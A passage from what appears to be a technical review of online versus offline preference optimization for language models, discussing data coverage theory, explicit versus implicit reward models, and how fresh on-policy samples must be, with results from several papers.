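Their counterexample again has three responses, and the data cover two of them. Suppose DPO underestimates the reward of both covered responses by the same amount $\delta$. Each then gets only $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ of the probability it should have, and the rest goes to the third response. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability there, and an error of 0.1 moves 63%. This error does not change the DPO loss, because the loss depends on the difference between the two rewards and the error cancels out. The reference policy gives the third response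 zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

To rule out such cases, an offline method needs global coverage, meaning that one finite bound $C_{\text{glo}}$ applies to the coefficients of all policies. Given that bound, DPO's shortfall from the best possible score on the RLHF objective is at most of order

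$$C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its implicit rewards on the reference policy's responses.

RLHF needs less coverage. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective has a KL divergence from the reference of at most $2R'/\beta$, so the data only need to cover policies within that distance. Song and colleagues call this local coverage. The shortfall is then of order $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{loc}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and may be far smaller. An offline method can't enforce this limit because it never samples the policy's own responses.

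This separation depends on the assumption that the reward model's scores are bounded, which benefits only RLHF. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, a reward model could give the third response an infinitely high score, and RLHF would fail in the same example. They defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, while a policy's implicit rewards have no natural limit.

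Both guarantees are also very weak for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{225}$ possible 50-token responses, so the reference must give at least one of them a probability of $10^{-225}$ or less. A policy that always wrote that response would have a coefficient of at least $10^{225}$. Local coverage is better but can still be poor. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit on KL divergence is 20, and RLHF could still make a response about 485 million times more likely. The theorems show one way offline training can fail, but they don't determine how large the gap will be.

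Offline training works as often as it does partly because models generalize. Song and colleagues illustrated this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 numbers that determined its reward. The preference data covered only 50 of them and left out the best one, but DPO still made the best response more likely, even as the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In another test, the responses had nothing in common from which a model could generalize. DPO again moved probability to responses outside the data, but now without regard to their quality. (The worked example in their proof of the first effect gives the unseen response the lowest reward instead of the highest, apparently because two numbers are swapped.)

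### HyPO: old labels and new samples

If the missing KL control is the problem, a developer could add it to DPO without collecting new labels. Song and colleagues built hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) on this idea. Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch from the fixed dataset. The current policy then generates responses to some prompts, and HyPO uses them to estimate and penalize the KL divergence from the reference policy. HyPO needs no reward model or value network, but it must generate text during training.

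They tested it on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using GPT-4 as the judge and averaging over three runs:

| Model | DPO, win rate | HyPO, win rate | DPO, KL | HyPO, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 42.17% | 46.44% | 44.90 | 27.07 |
| 2.8B | 44.39% | 50.50% | 68.95 | 48.98 |

The win rates at 1.4 billion parameters varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so the improvement there is uncertain, but it is clearer at 2.8 billion. For general chat, the researchers trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

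HyPO's new samples have no preference labels, so these gains are good evidence that controlling KL on the policy's own responses helps. But HyPO had a lower win rate than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward function may generalize better than a policy's implicit rewards. Other researchers doubt that regularization is the main cause of the gap.

### Is the weakness in the data or in the loss?

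Song and colleagues' results concern DPO and IPO, not all offline methods. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that over-optimization happens because existing algorithms use offline data badly, not because the data contain too little information.

Huang and colleagues use single-policy coverage as their standard, which a method meets if the amount of data it needs to compete with a given policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy. Such a method can't do much worse than the best policy that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak to achieve this, even in RLHF, because a policy can have a modest KL divergence from the reference and still make some responses vastly more likely than the reference does.

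Their method, $\chi$PO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log z$, with $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $\chi$PO uses $\beta(z + \log z)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward difference of 0.69 between two responses is enough for DPO to raise the probability of one by a factor of 1,000 relative to the other. $\chi$PO requires a difference of about 100 for the same change, if the other response keeps its original probability. Large increases in probability therefore require much stronger evidence under $\chi$PO. Huang and colleagues prove that $\chi$PO needs only single-policy coverage if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that no method can achieve this guarantee for general preferences, which may include cycles.

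The proof for $\chi$PO assumes that the reference policy generated the data, which is false for many public datasets. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They train several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the dataset and favour responses that have a reasonable probability under all of them. Their guarantee covers only policies that store a separate probability for each response, but the method also improved on DPO in experiments with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. The need for global coverage is thus a weakness of DPO-like losses, and a better offline loss can reduce that need.

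### Coverage that improves during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed by the dataset. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how coverage changes during an online run. Its algorithm is online DPO with one large batch of new pairs per round.

They study policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big),$$

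where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numbers, or features, describing a response. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. The features also allow a less demanding measure of coverage. If $V(\pi)$ is the covariance matrix of the features of responses from $\pi$, the coefficient is the smallest $C$ for which

$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C\,V(\pi),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the target policy. In words, the target's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as the data in any direction of the feature space. This coefficient is never larger than the maximum probability ratio and may be much smaller, since data on one response are informative about others with similar features.

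If the current policy's weights are at a distance $r$ from the target's, the coverage coefficient is at most $e^{2r}$. This limit is about 403 at a distance of 3, 20 at 1.5, and 4.5 at 0.75. The squared error after a round of training is roughly proportional to the coefficient at the start of the round, divided by the batch size. A large enough first batch therefore brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better and the same number of labels reduces the error further. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. Ordinary sampling from the current policy is enough to achieve it, without special exploration.

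To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, the number of comparisons needed is, up to constants and minor logarithmic factors,

$$\text{offline: at least } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\quad \text{online: } \max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big\}.$$

Here $C$ is the worst coefficient within distance $R$ of the target, and $R$ limits how far the starting policy can be from the target. The part of the online requirement that depends on coverage grows only like $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 4.6, while $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000.

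The total saving is smaller than it appears from those two numbers, because the online requirement also includes a term that does not depend on coverage. With $C = 1{,}000$ and $R = 5$, and ignoring constants, offline training needs at least 10 million comparisons and online training about 250,000, or 40 times fewer. Both need a first batch of at least about $C$ comparisons. Kim and colleagues show that, under a further condition on how quickly coverage improves, the best schedule uses large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

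### What the proof assumes about labels

The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a target policy that the features can represent exactly, and a source of labels that follows the true preferences. The last assumption matters most for the DeepMind experiment, because the proxy preference model's labels all derived from the offline dataset. The online training used no preference information from outside that dataset, so it falls under the lower bound of Kim and colleagues, which applies to every method that uses only offline comparisons.

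Their theory can explain why an online policy quickly learns what its labeller prefers, but not why it should score higher with the golden model than an offline policy that started from the same labels. The theory better fits the experiments of Guo and colleagues, in which a large language model supplied new judgements throughout training.

### A sampler designed in advance

Kim and colleagues also removed the dependence on $C$ by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, which the developer calculates before training. This distribution is based on G-optimal design, a statistical technique that chooses measurements to minimize the largest uncertainty in any prediction. Two rounds are then enough, with batches of roughly $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $d$ is the number of features.

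Half of the data could therefore exist before training begins, so carefully chosen offline data can replace much of the online exploration. The method is still far from practical for language models because it requires a known set of features and a separate calculation for every prompt. Kim and colleagues did not include it in their experiments.

They did test ordinary on-policy DPO. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts over five rounds, using new samples labelled by a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The offline version made five passes over the first round's data, which the same reward model had labelled. Averaged over five runs, the online model kept improving, while the offline model levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

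Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 31.97% on AlpacaEval 2, a general chat benchmark, before training. Three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.26%, and three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.83%, 43.16% and then 45.44%. The online advantage was larger (43.99% against 36.45%) when the policy learned from the probability that one response was better, rather than from a simple choice between the two. These results are consistent with online training improving coverage, but the researchers didn't measure coverage during the runs. The online models also saw several times as many different response pairs, which could have helped by itself.

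### Which DeepMind results the theories predict

Coverage, defined as a ratio, explains well why data from DeepMind's final online policy failed, since that data left out the weak responses the SFT model usually wrote. Local coverage also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that pairs close to the SFT model worked best. HyPO's lower KL divergence supports the idea that offline training wastes its KL budget.

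The shuffling result is harder to explain by coverage. If the last tenth of an online run came from policies much like the final one, the final policy's coverage coefficient against the shuffled data is at most about 10. In that case the data cover the final policy well, and a method with a single-policy guarantee should be able to compete with it, given enough data. IPO has no such guarantee, so its failure on the shuffled data doesn't contradict Song and colleagues. But IPO succeeded on the same pairs in their original order, and the coverage conditions of Song and colleagues don't depend on order.

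The work of Kim and colleagues looks more promising, because in an online run each batch suits the policy that trains on it. But the order of the data shouldn't matter much in their setting either. With their simplified policies, the DPO loss on the pooled data has a single minimum, and the pool includes the informative batches from late in the run. Under their theory, shuffled data should therefore work about as well as online training. It roughly did with the Best-of-2 loss. With IPO, shuffled data did not match online training on most tasks for the 770-million-parameter policies, though larger policies came closer.

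A likely reason is that these theories assume the learner finds the best fit to its data, whereas a small network's result also depends on the path training takes. Song and colleagues say that their analysis does not consider optimization. The online policies' chance-level classification accuracy is also consistent with this explanation, since it suggests that they were far from optimal.

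## Whether a separate reward model explains the gap

DeepMind's online runs used responses from the current policy and a separate preference model to label them, while the offline runs used neither. Tang and colleagues emphasized the responses. In March 2025, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues argued in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that such responses have no value in themselves, and that online training performs better because it learns a reward model first.

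### New samples without new information

Tang and colleagues had already pointed out that, by a theorem called the data processing inequality, labels calculated from old data cannot add information about human preferences. Swamy and colleagues add that on-policy samples aren't strictly necessary. Given a reward model, one could in principle compute its best policy by working backwards from the ends of all possible responses, without sampling any.

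The inequality limits the information in the data, not how much of it a training run extracts. DeepMind's replayed and shuffled runs used identical pairs and labels, yet usually produced policies of different quality. Redundant samples can therefore still help a network that doesn't learn everything it could from its data.

### A detour that should change nothing

Swamy and colleagues also proved that, under ideal conditions, using a separate reward model makes no difference. As in DPO, any policy is also an implicit reward model, while an explicit reward model outputs a score through an added layer.

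The simplest version of the theorem has no reference policy and sets $\beta$ to 1. Offline training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ whose log-probabilities best fit the preference pairs. Suppose that the explicit reward models can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the policies. The best-fitting explicit model is then $\hat r(x,y) = \log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$, give or take a constant for each prompt. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus turns this reward into the policy

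$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)\big)\;=\;\hat\pi(y\mid x),$$

which is the policy that offline training had already found. The result holds for any amount of data and any coverage. A second version includes the reference policy, and needs the further assumption that the network can represent the best possible DPO policy. Both versions assume that training finds the exact optimum.

### The summarization experiments

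To test whether the equivalence held in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both online and offline training. They spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO, then used the same hyperparameters for both. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same roughly 93,000 human preference pairs.

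For online DPO, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's summaries with human-written ones. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, from three seeds:

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
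| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the SFT model beat one offline pass by about six points at both sizes, using the same number of gradient steps. A round of online DPO also improved the offline policy, and at 1.4 billion parameters it helped much more than a second offline pass. Each evaluation used 600 posts, so a single win rate has a margin of error of about four points. The overall advantage is convincing, but differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

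The researchers collected all the samples before training began to save computation. Guo and colleagues' definitions make this offline training on the starting model's own responses, so the gradual shift remains. DeepMind's online policies generated new responses at every step, so the two studies did not test quite the same thing.

### More prompts and narrower data

Redundant data might make a solution easier to find, just as extra digits make a Sudoku puzzle easier even when the original ones already determine the answer. Swamy and colleagues tested this idea by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the data for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. The added samples came from the starting policy, so the test doesn't cover samples from later in training.

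Another possible explanation was that reward models make better use of a varied dataset than policies do. The researchers replaced the human pairs with a narrower set, in which the SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the winner. On this set, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 56.8% with offline DPO, 58.8% with online DPO starting from the SFT model, and 65.2% with online DPO starting from the offline policy. Swamy and colleagues cite the last figure as evidence against this explanation, because online training still helped.

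When the offline pairs also came from the SFT model, online DPO from that model was only two points ahead, even though its reward model could pick the best and worst of 25 summaries. However, the offline policy had labels directly from GPT-4o, which was also the judge. The large gain came when the researchers collected new samples from the improved policy. This seems to support the view that up-to-date samples matter, although the model trained on those samples also trained for longer.

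### Explicit and implicit reward models compared

Swamy and colleagues found a clear difference between explicit and implicit reward models. Explicit models fitted held-out human preferences best, followed by implicit models without a reference policy, then DPO policies. The order was the same when each model picked the best of up to 25 summaries. All the models started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same pairs.

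The size of the explicit reward model hardly mattered. One with 1.4 billion parameters selected summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as one with 6.9 billion. Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging summaries takes a simpler function than writing them. However, picking the best of 25 summaries optimizes only weakly against the reward model, with a KL divergence of about 2.3 by the formula that Gao and colleagues use. They found that larger reward models did better when policies were optimized against them much harder.

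### Why judging might be easier to learn

A task has a generation-verification gap if recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for several phenomena. For example, a model may recognize a fact it cannot recall, or a problem may have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Swamy and colleagues mean that the reward function is simpler than the policy that maximizes it, which is close to the second of these.

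They illustrate this with a maze. A model can judge a route just by checking that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, but to produce one, it has to know which way to go from every position.

A language model faces a similar problem at every token. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write out what the ideal RLHF policy has to represent. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each possible next token by $\exp(q/\beta)$ and rescales, where

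$$q \;=\; \beta\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{endings}\,\sim\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\Big].$$

The average covers every way the reference policy might finish the response after that token. A reward model scores one finished response, while the policy has to predict the scores of all possible endings.

Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues therefore propose that the first stage of online training finds a fairly simple reward model that fits the preference data, and the second finds a policy that is optimal for that model. The two stages search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches among all policies, including many that fit the data just as well but aren't optimal for any simple reward.

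Swamy and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, offline training would match RLHF if developers could restrict it to the smaller set. They know of no practical way to do this except by learning a reward model and optimizing a policy against it.

### Two tasks where the advantage should vanish

If this hypothesis is right, online training should not help when judging a response is as complicated as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

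The first experiment made the writing task simpler by asking for two-word summaries. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, chose the winners and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Offline DPO reached 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised this only to 23.2%. In the main experiment, the same extra round had added almost ten points.

The next experiment made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. To predict this score exactly, a reward model would need the reference for every post, and a model with the references could output them directly. Offline DPO scored 0.354, offline followed by online DPO scored 0.352, and a second offline pass scored 0.358.

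Both results match the prediction, but the reward model in the ROUGE-L test may have been inaccurate, since nobody could reliably guess the wording of a reference they had not seen. Bad labels would make online training useless whatever causes the gap. The two-word test is more informative because GPT-4o wrote its offline pairs, which should have left plenty of room for the policy's own samples to help. But there are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so good coverage is easier and new samples have less to add.

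The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will close with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would determine the best policy directly. When Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of preference data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They infer that even the full dataset was far too small to close it, which is possible but leaves the prediction untested.

### A rival explanation for poor implicit reward models

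Razin and colleagues agree that policies tend to be worse reward models but dispute that the difficulty of writing answers is the reason. If it were, a policy should struggle to recognize answers it cannot produce, but their model recognized Hamiltonian cycles almost perfectly without ever generating one.

They instead blame sensitivity to exact wording. When training raises an explicit model's score for one response, it also tends to raise the scores of responses that the network represents similarly, such as paraphrases. An implicit score comes from the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising one token's probability takes probability away from its alternatives, which may be the words a paraphrase would use.

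To demonstrate this, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds classified the original responses perfectly. The explicit models also classified paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit models were right about only 2% of them. That is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed most of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

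The difference was less extreme with real preference data. Across six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on general chat, explicit models were usually more accurate on ordinary held-out responses and on paraphrased or translated ones. But implicit models did equally well or better when tested on mathematics or code instead of chat.

This explanation would also account for much of what Swamy and colleagues observed, since an online policy writes responses worded differently from those in the dataset, and an explicit model is better at judging them. The explanation fits the two-word result less well. Razin and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with one-token responses, an implicit model learns nothing about tokens outside its training data, while an explicit model can generalize to them. An explicit model should therefore have had an advantage on very short summaries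 too.

### Models that cannot represent the ideal

The equivalence theorem also fails if one of the models is too limited. Shi and colleagues worked out what happens with unlimited data and perfect optimization when the reward model cannot represent the true reward, the policy cannot represent the best policy, or both:

| | Reward model is adequate | Reward model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy is adequate** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
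| **Policy is too limited** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

If the reward model and the policy are both too limited but can represent the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO again perform equally well, and online DPO can beat them. This advantage for online DPO resembles DeepMind's result but may not explain it, because, like the theory of Kim and colleagues, it assumes true preference labels for the new responses, which DeepMind's online policies did not have. Shi and colleagues also constructed a case with an adequate reward model and a limited policy in which online DPO, even with a carefully designed sampler, was no better than offline DPO.

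Their result for limited data is closer to the hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues. Suppose, in a two-token example, a response has $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the first token's contribution to the reward. A reward model that exploits this sparsity can reach an error of about $k\log d/n$ from $n$ comparisons. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because its policy also has to represent what may follow the first token, which brings in all the other features. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, and ignoring constants, the reward model's error would be about a third of DPO's.

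The theorem assumes an estimator that explicitly searches for the few relevant features, and this search is generally impractical. A practical alternative has a weaker guarantee, which is no better than DPO's at the sample sizes where the lower bound for DPO applies. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator. However, in experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, explicit reward models learned preferences better than DPO as the researchers reduced the training data from 9,000 pairs to 1,000.

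Research on imitation learning also points to the policy's limits. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) studied students that learn from an expert model in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* Offline training was enough to match the expert when the student could represent the expert's policy. An earlier abstract, *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning*, reports this for reasoning tasks and Countdown, a number puzzle. The 2026 paper also proves that when the student cannot represent the expert's policy, offline training faces a limit that more data cannot remove, even if a response is a single step. Online training can do well in such cases. Imitating an expert is a different problem from learning preferences, but the result would fit DeepMind's finding that shuffled data worked better with larger policies.

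### Distilling the preference model into offline training

If a separate reward model explains the gap, offline training should improve when it has access to one. Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026). Their setup resembled DeepMind's. A 7-billion-parameter golden reward model labelled dialogue pairs from Anthropic's dataset and evaluated the results. The policy and the explicit preference model both started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoint.

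Their method, DP3O, keeps the original pairs but softens the labels. If the explicit model gives the labelled winner a probability $\hat p$ of being better, DP3O trains the policy's implicit preference towards

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p.$$

Ordinary DPO always uses a target of 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\hat p = 0.6$, DP3O's target is 0.8, so the policy learns less from a pair whose responses the explicit model rates as close.

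The researchers compared DP3O with iterative DPO, in which the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt in a new batch, a labeller picked the best and worst, and the process ran for three rounds. The win rates are averages of comparisons with the SFT model and with the dataset's preferred responses:

| Method | New responses | Preference signal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | Dataset labels | 63.26% |
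| DP3O | No | Dataset labels and explicit model's probabilities | 67.95% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | Implicit model's choices | 66.76% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | Explicit model's choices | 72.69% |
| Iterative DP3O | Yes | Explicit model's probabilities | 74.25% |

With new responses, switching from an implicit to an explicit labeller added about six points. This is the best direct evidence that the kind of labeller matters, since the two runs were otherwise identical. DP3O closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO without any new responses. Two methods that softened every label by a fixed amount did worse than ordinary DPO, so softer targets alone do not explain DP3O's gain.

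New responses also helped, adding more than three points over offline DPO even with an implicit labeller. Iterative DPO with the explicit labeller still scored almost five points higher than DP3O. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, which is generous given the gap in this experiment, though DP3O took 1.55 hours to train instead of 2.67.

Iterative training also depended heavily on accurate labels. When noise reversed 45% of the judge's preferences, three rounds of iterative DPO ended with an average win rate of 11%, compared with 38% for offline DPO, which did not use the judge.

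Zhang and colleagues attribute the explicit model's advantage to the smaller range of preference functions it can represent. When they trained both kinds of model on random labels, the implicit model memorized the labels, while the explicit one did no better than guessing. If the two differ in what they can represent, the equivalence theorem does not apply and the gap is less paradoxical. But the explicit model also had a large trainable network behind its scoring layer, so its failure to memorize the labels in three passes may mean only that it memorizes more slowly.

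### Why a better labeller is not enough

DeepMind's results rule out the simplest reward-model explanation, that online training performs better because its labels are better. Offline training performed worse than online training even with the more accurate golden labels, both on the original pairs and on the final online policy's responses. Offline IPO also performed worse on most tasks when trained on the shuffled online data with the proxy's own labels.

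DP3O would probably have helped less in that setting too. Its theoretical benefit comes from replacing random labels with probabilities, so it disappears when the better response always wins. DeepMind's golden labels had no randomness, yet the gap remained.

These results do not rule out the hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues, which concerns the search for a policy rather than the accuracy of the labels. Offline training on shuffled pairs could fit the proxy's labels without finding a policy that is optimal for the proxy. But the hypothesis does not explain why the same pairs worked in their original order. If the advantage came only from needing fewer examples to learn a simple reward, their order should not matter.

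Fresh samples explain the effect of order more naturally, but they don't explain why an explicit labeller did so much better than an implicit one when both labelled new responses. Online training most likely benefits from both fresh samples and a separate reward model. The reward model can judge responses that are not in the dataset, and the current policy supplies the responses for which its judgement is most useful.

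### An experiment to separate the accounts

No published study has varied the labeller and the freshness of the responses independently in one setup. A developer could do this by training an explicit proxy and a DPO policy on the same golden-labelled pairs, then freezing both as labellers. Each would label fresh responses in its own online run, as well as the same shuffled set of responses from an earlier run. The four resulting policies would be trained with the same loss and number of pairs, using two responses per prompt instead of the best and worst of a larger batch.

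| Responses | Labeller | Expected if the labeller matters most | Expected if freshness matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Explicit proxy | Good | Good |
| Fresh | Frozen DPO policy | Poor | Good |
| Shuffled | Explicit proxy | Good | Poor |
| Shuffled | Frozen DPO policy | Poor | Poor |

If the explicit proxy did better, the developer could repeat its runs with enough labels flipped at random that the proxy agreed with the golden model only as often as the DPO policy did. Any remaining advantage would have to come from the kind of mistakes each labeller makes, as Razin and colleagues would expect, rather than how many it makes.

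Testing whether simplicity matters would require changing the golden reward while keeping the length of the responses fixed. One version of the reward could depend on a few features of a response and another on many. Both the online and offline policies would need enough extra comparisons to keep the proxy equally accurate on the harder version. If Swamy and colleagues are right, the online advantage should shrink as the reward becomes as complicated as the policy, whereas it should stay about the same if fresh samples are the main cause.

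## How fresh the samples must be, and when offline data suffices

If fresh samples account for part of the online advantage, developers need to know how fresh the samples must be. Generating new responses after every update is slow, and a little shuffling had done little harm in DeepMind's runs. Online and offline training are the two ends of a scale. Let $s$ be the number of policy updates before the developer copies the policy's weights into the model that generates the responses. Training is fully online at $s=1$, where the current policy generates every pair, and offline at $s=\infty$, where the starting model generates them all. Anything in between is semi-online, including iterative DPO, which uses a long interval, often a whole pass over the prompts.

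### Refreshing every ten or a hundred updates

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and chat at several points on this scale. In mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and each pair contained a correct and an incorrect response. In chat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored several responses to a real user's request, and the best and worst formed the pair. The offline run used the starting model's own responses and the same source of labels as the other runs, so this is a cleaner test of freshness than DeepMind's main comparison.

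They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, which replaces PPO's value network. GRPO raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

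Math500 is a set of mathematics problems, and Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests. The table gives accuracy on Math500, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4-1106 as judge, and the Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as judge.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
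| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and AlpacaEval 2, and occasionally refreshing the samples recovered nearly all of the rest. On Arena-Hard, however, refreshing every 10 updates left the model seven points behind online DPO with this judge, though less than two points behind with GPT-4-1106 as the judge. The ranking of the refreshed runs isn't very informative, since refreshing every 5 updates did worse than every 10 on AlpacaEval 2. GRPO's ranking against online DPO was also inconsistent, behind on one chat benchmark and ahead on the other.

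In mathematics, the offline run kept the starting model as its reference policy throughout, while the semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference along with the model that wrote the responses. Some of the five-point gap could therefore come from those runs' freedom to move further from the starting model. The gap was much larger in chat, where all the runs kept a fixed reference.

Updating the reference also makes online DPO very similar to GRPO. If the reference equals the current policy at every step, $h_\theta$ is always zero, and DPO's update is

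$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

When a group consists of one correct and one wrong answer, GRPO gives them advantages of ½ and −½. Apart from GRPO's small KL penalty, its update then points in the same direction as DPO's, so it is not very surprising that the two methods scored within a point of each other on Math500.

The number of updates between refreshes is only a rough measure of how fresh the samples are. Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing every 100 updates worked well in mathematics but was too unstable for chat. The chat runs had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates meant about three passes over them, whereas in mathematics 100 updates covered 6,400 of more than 250,000 problems. Repetition probably made old samples more harmful, although some training settings also differed. Repetition could also have hurt the offline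 chat run, because its 1,500 updates amounted to about 48 passes over the prompts.

### What less frequent refreshing saves

A semi-online run can generate as many responses as an online one, but it spends less time waiting for updates. If the model that generates responses is refreshed every 100 updates, it can answer all the prompts for the next 100 steps in parallel, on separate machines, while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the benefit to be greater with longer intervals and larger models, but they don't report how much time they saved.

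DPO also needs only two responses in memory for each training step, whereas GRPO trains on the whole group. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to use the responses that DPO discards by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, but this made no substantial difference.

Frequent sampling also caused problems. When the researchers kept the reference model fixed in online mathematics runs, responses could become very short and accuracy fell. In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer ones higher, so the researchers chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward. Outputs in the mathematics runs also became much less random, as measured by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and adding a term to preserve entropy did not reliably help.

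### When the best responses are rare

How much freshness matters depends partly on the task. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with artificial rewards based on response length. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the best ones were much shorter than those the reference policy usually produced. In another, the best length was the dataset's average, which the reference policy already produced often. In both tasks, the feedback came from a proxy reward model trained on preference pairs.

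The policies trained with PPO in minibatches of 64 responses, but generated between 64 and 256 responses at a time. With 256, the policy had been updated three times since generating the responses by the time it trained on the last minibatch. This delay slowed progress when short responses were best, but made almost no difference when responses of average length were best.

Online sampling can help even when the dataset covers the best responses well. In a third task, Tajwar and colleagues filled the preference data with very short responses, which were the best ones for that task, but the reference policy seldom wrote anything so short. Fresh samples helped even more there. The benefit depends on how far the best responses are from what the model tends to write. The dataset still matters because the reward model has to learn from it which new responses are good.

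The harmful delays here were far shorter than the 100 updates that Llama tolerated in mathematics. However, the algorithms and learning rates differed, and the number of updates is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. Tajwar and colleagues measured that movement directly in a simpler test with ten-token responses. With larger batches, the policy drifted further from the version that had generated its data and learned more slowly, especially when the reference policy rarely produced the best responses.

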